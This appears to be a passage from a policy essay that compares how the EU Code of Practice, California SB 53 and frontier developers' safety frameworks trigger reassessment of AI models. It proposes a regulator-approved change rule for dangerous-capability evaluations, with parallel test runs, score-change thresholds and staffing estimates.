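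Models and evaluations change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days later. If a regulator had taken six months from the release of GPT-5.1 to approve a change in that model's tests, it would have finished about five months after GPT-5.2 came out.

### What triggers a new assessment

The current rules and frameworks mostly describe in words when a developer has to assess an AI model again.

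| Rules | What calls for a new or updated assessment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A material change in the AI model's capabilities, tools or use; a serious incident; better testing methods or doubts about earlier tests; six months since the last report, for the most capable models | The developer judges what is material |
| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" AI model | The developer's framework says what counts as substantial |
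| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Three to six months since the last risk report; release of a significantly more capable AI model | Several smaller updates can fall between reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | A new frontier model; an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability; a significant change in how people can use the model | The developer has to notice the gain before the rule applies |
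| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | No number defines either |

The Code is the most useful of these for a use test because it states explicitly that a change in testing methods can make an old assessment out of date. A developer that learned in June how to get 52 per cent from its January model would have good reason to update its report, but could still argue that the difference was not material.

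Earlier frameworks had firmer triggers. The policy that Anthropic replaced in 2026 required a comprehensive assessment when effective computing power (the amount used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in further training and elicitation had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation after a sixfold increase or three months of progress. An outsider could have checked such triggers fairly easily, and the time-based ones caught small improvements as they added up. But computing power has become a poorer guide to capability as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, so a regulator would do better to base its triggers on test scores and permissions.

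### A change rule for safety evaluations

A change rule for AI could start from Article 115. The developer would write a change policy, and the regulator would approve it once and then approve any later amendments. The policy would sort changes mainly by their direction, as the EBA proposes for banks' checks on their models.

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Amending the change policy, raising a threshold, or dropping a danger from the tests | Get approval first |
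| Replacing a test, or testing in a way that lowers scores | Give ten working days' notice and run the old and new tests side by side |
| Using a new AI model internally, releasing it, or widening its permissions | Give notice beforehand, with results for that version |
| Adding tasks, or improving elicitation in a way that raises scores | Apply the results at once and report them within a month |

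Only the changes in the first row would still need approval. For the rest, developers would notify the regulator, which could object during the notice period but would not have to act for the change to go ahead.

To find out which changes matter, the developer would run a quick automated test on every version of an AI model that staff or customers use. It would run a full evaluation whenever the score had moved by ten points since the last full evaluation, whether in one step or several. The count would restart only after a full evaluation, not each new year as it does for insurers, so a developer could not avoid the evaluation by waiting.

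The developer would need to keep one running total for score changes caused by updates to the AI model and another for those caused by changes to the tests. Suppose five updates each make an AI model four points better at a set of hacking tasks, which raises its true score from 30 to 50. Over the same months, the developer makes five changes to the tests, such as allowing fewer attempts per task and simplifying the tools, and each lowers the score by four points. The reported score stays at 30, and a single total that subtracted the losses from the gains would also show no net change. With separate totals, each would reach 12 points at the third change and trigger a full evaluation.

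Suppose a developer replaces both its AI model and its set of hacking tasks. Running the old and new tests side by side separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the tasks.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old AI model | 40 per cent | 28 per cent |
| New AI model | 48 per cent | 36 per cent |

Without the parallel runs, the developer would report a fall from 40 to 36 per cent. The full table shows that the AI model improved by eight points and that the new test is 12 points harder. If the old threshold was 50, the equivalent on the new test is about 38, so the new model is two points short of the threshold rather than 14. JPMorgan could have made the same comparison by running its old risk model alongside the new one for a few weeks, because the gap between $132 million and $66 million would have come from the change of risk model, not from the portfolio.

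The conversion is only approximate, since the new test may not be exactly 12 points harder for every AI model. It fails once models score near the maximum on the old test. If both models scored 98 per cent on the old tasks, the comparison would not show how much the newer model had improved. Developers would therefore have to introduce a replacement test early, perhaps when a model first completes 80 per cent of the old tasks.

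While the old and new tests ran in parallel, the stricter result would count. If the old test put an AI model above its threshold and the new one put it below, the developer would keep the stronger safeguards until the regulator accepted the new test. The developer could use its best measurement immediately for its own decisions, but it could not relax safeguards because of a lenient test that no outsider had reviewed.

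The rule requires two extra runs each time a test changes, the old model on the new test and the new model on the old one. If a full evaluation costs $500,000 and a developer runs 12 a year, it spends $6 million, and four test changes a year would add $4 million. The developer could save much of that added cost by repeating only the automated parts, but the parts that need human experts are usually the most informative.

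If the stricter result counts, developers will sometimes have to act on a false alarm. For example, if the answers to the old tasks had leaked onto the internet and an AI model had learned them in training, its high score would be meaningless but would still count until the regulator agreed. A developer should be able to ask for a ruling within ten working days, though some would still miss a launch date because of a faulty test.

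Developers might also put off improving their tests. Better elicitation raises scores and takes effect immediately, so a developer close to a threshold has a reason to leave its tests unchanged. The change rule can't prevent this by itself. The regulator could compare the developer's scores with those of outside testers, much as the PRA compares internal models with the standard formula, and ask for an explanation if the gap widens.

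Finally, the regulator would need staff to read the notices. If ten developers each sent 40 a year, and each notice took half a day to read, reading them would take about one full-time employee. Spending a week on every tenth notice would take almost another. The team would be small, but its members would need the expertise to recognise a suspicious change within ten working days and the authority to stop it before the developer acted on the new result.
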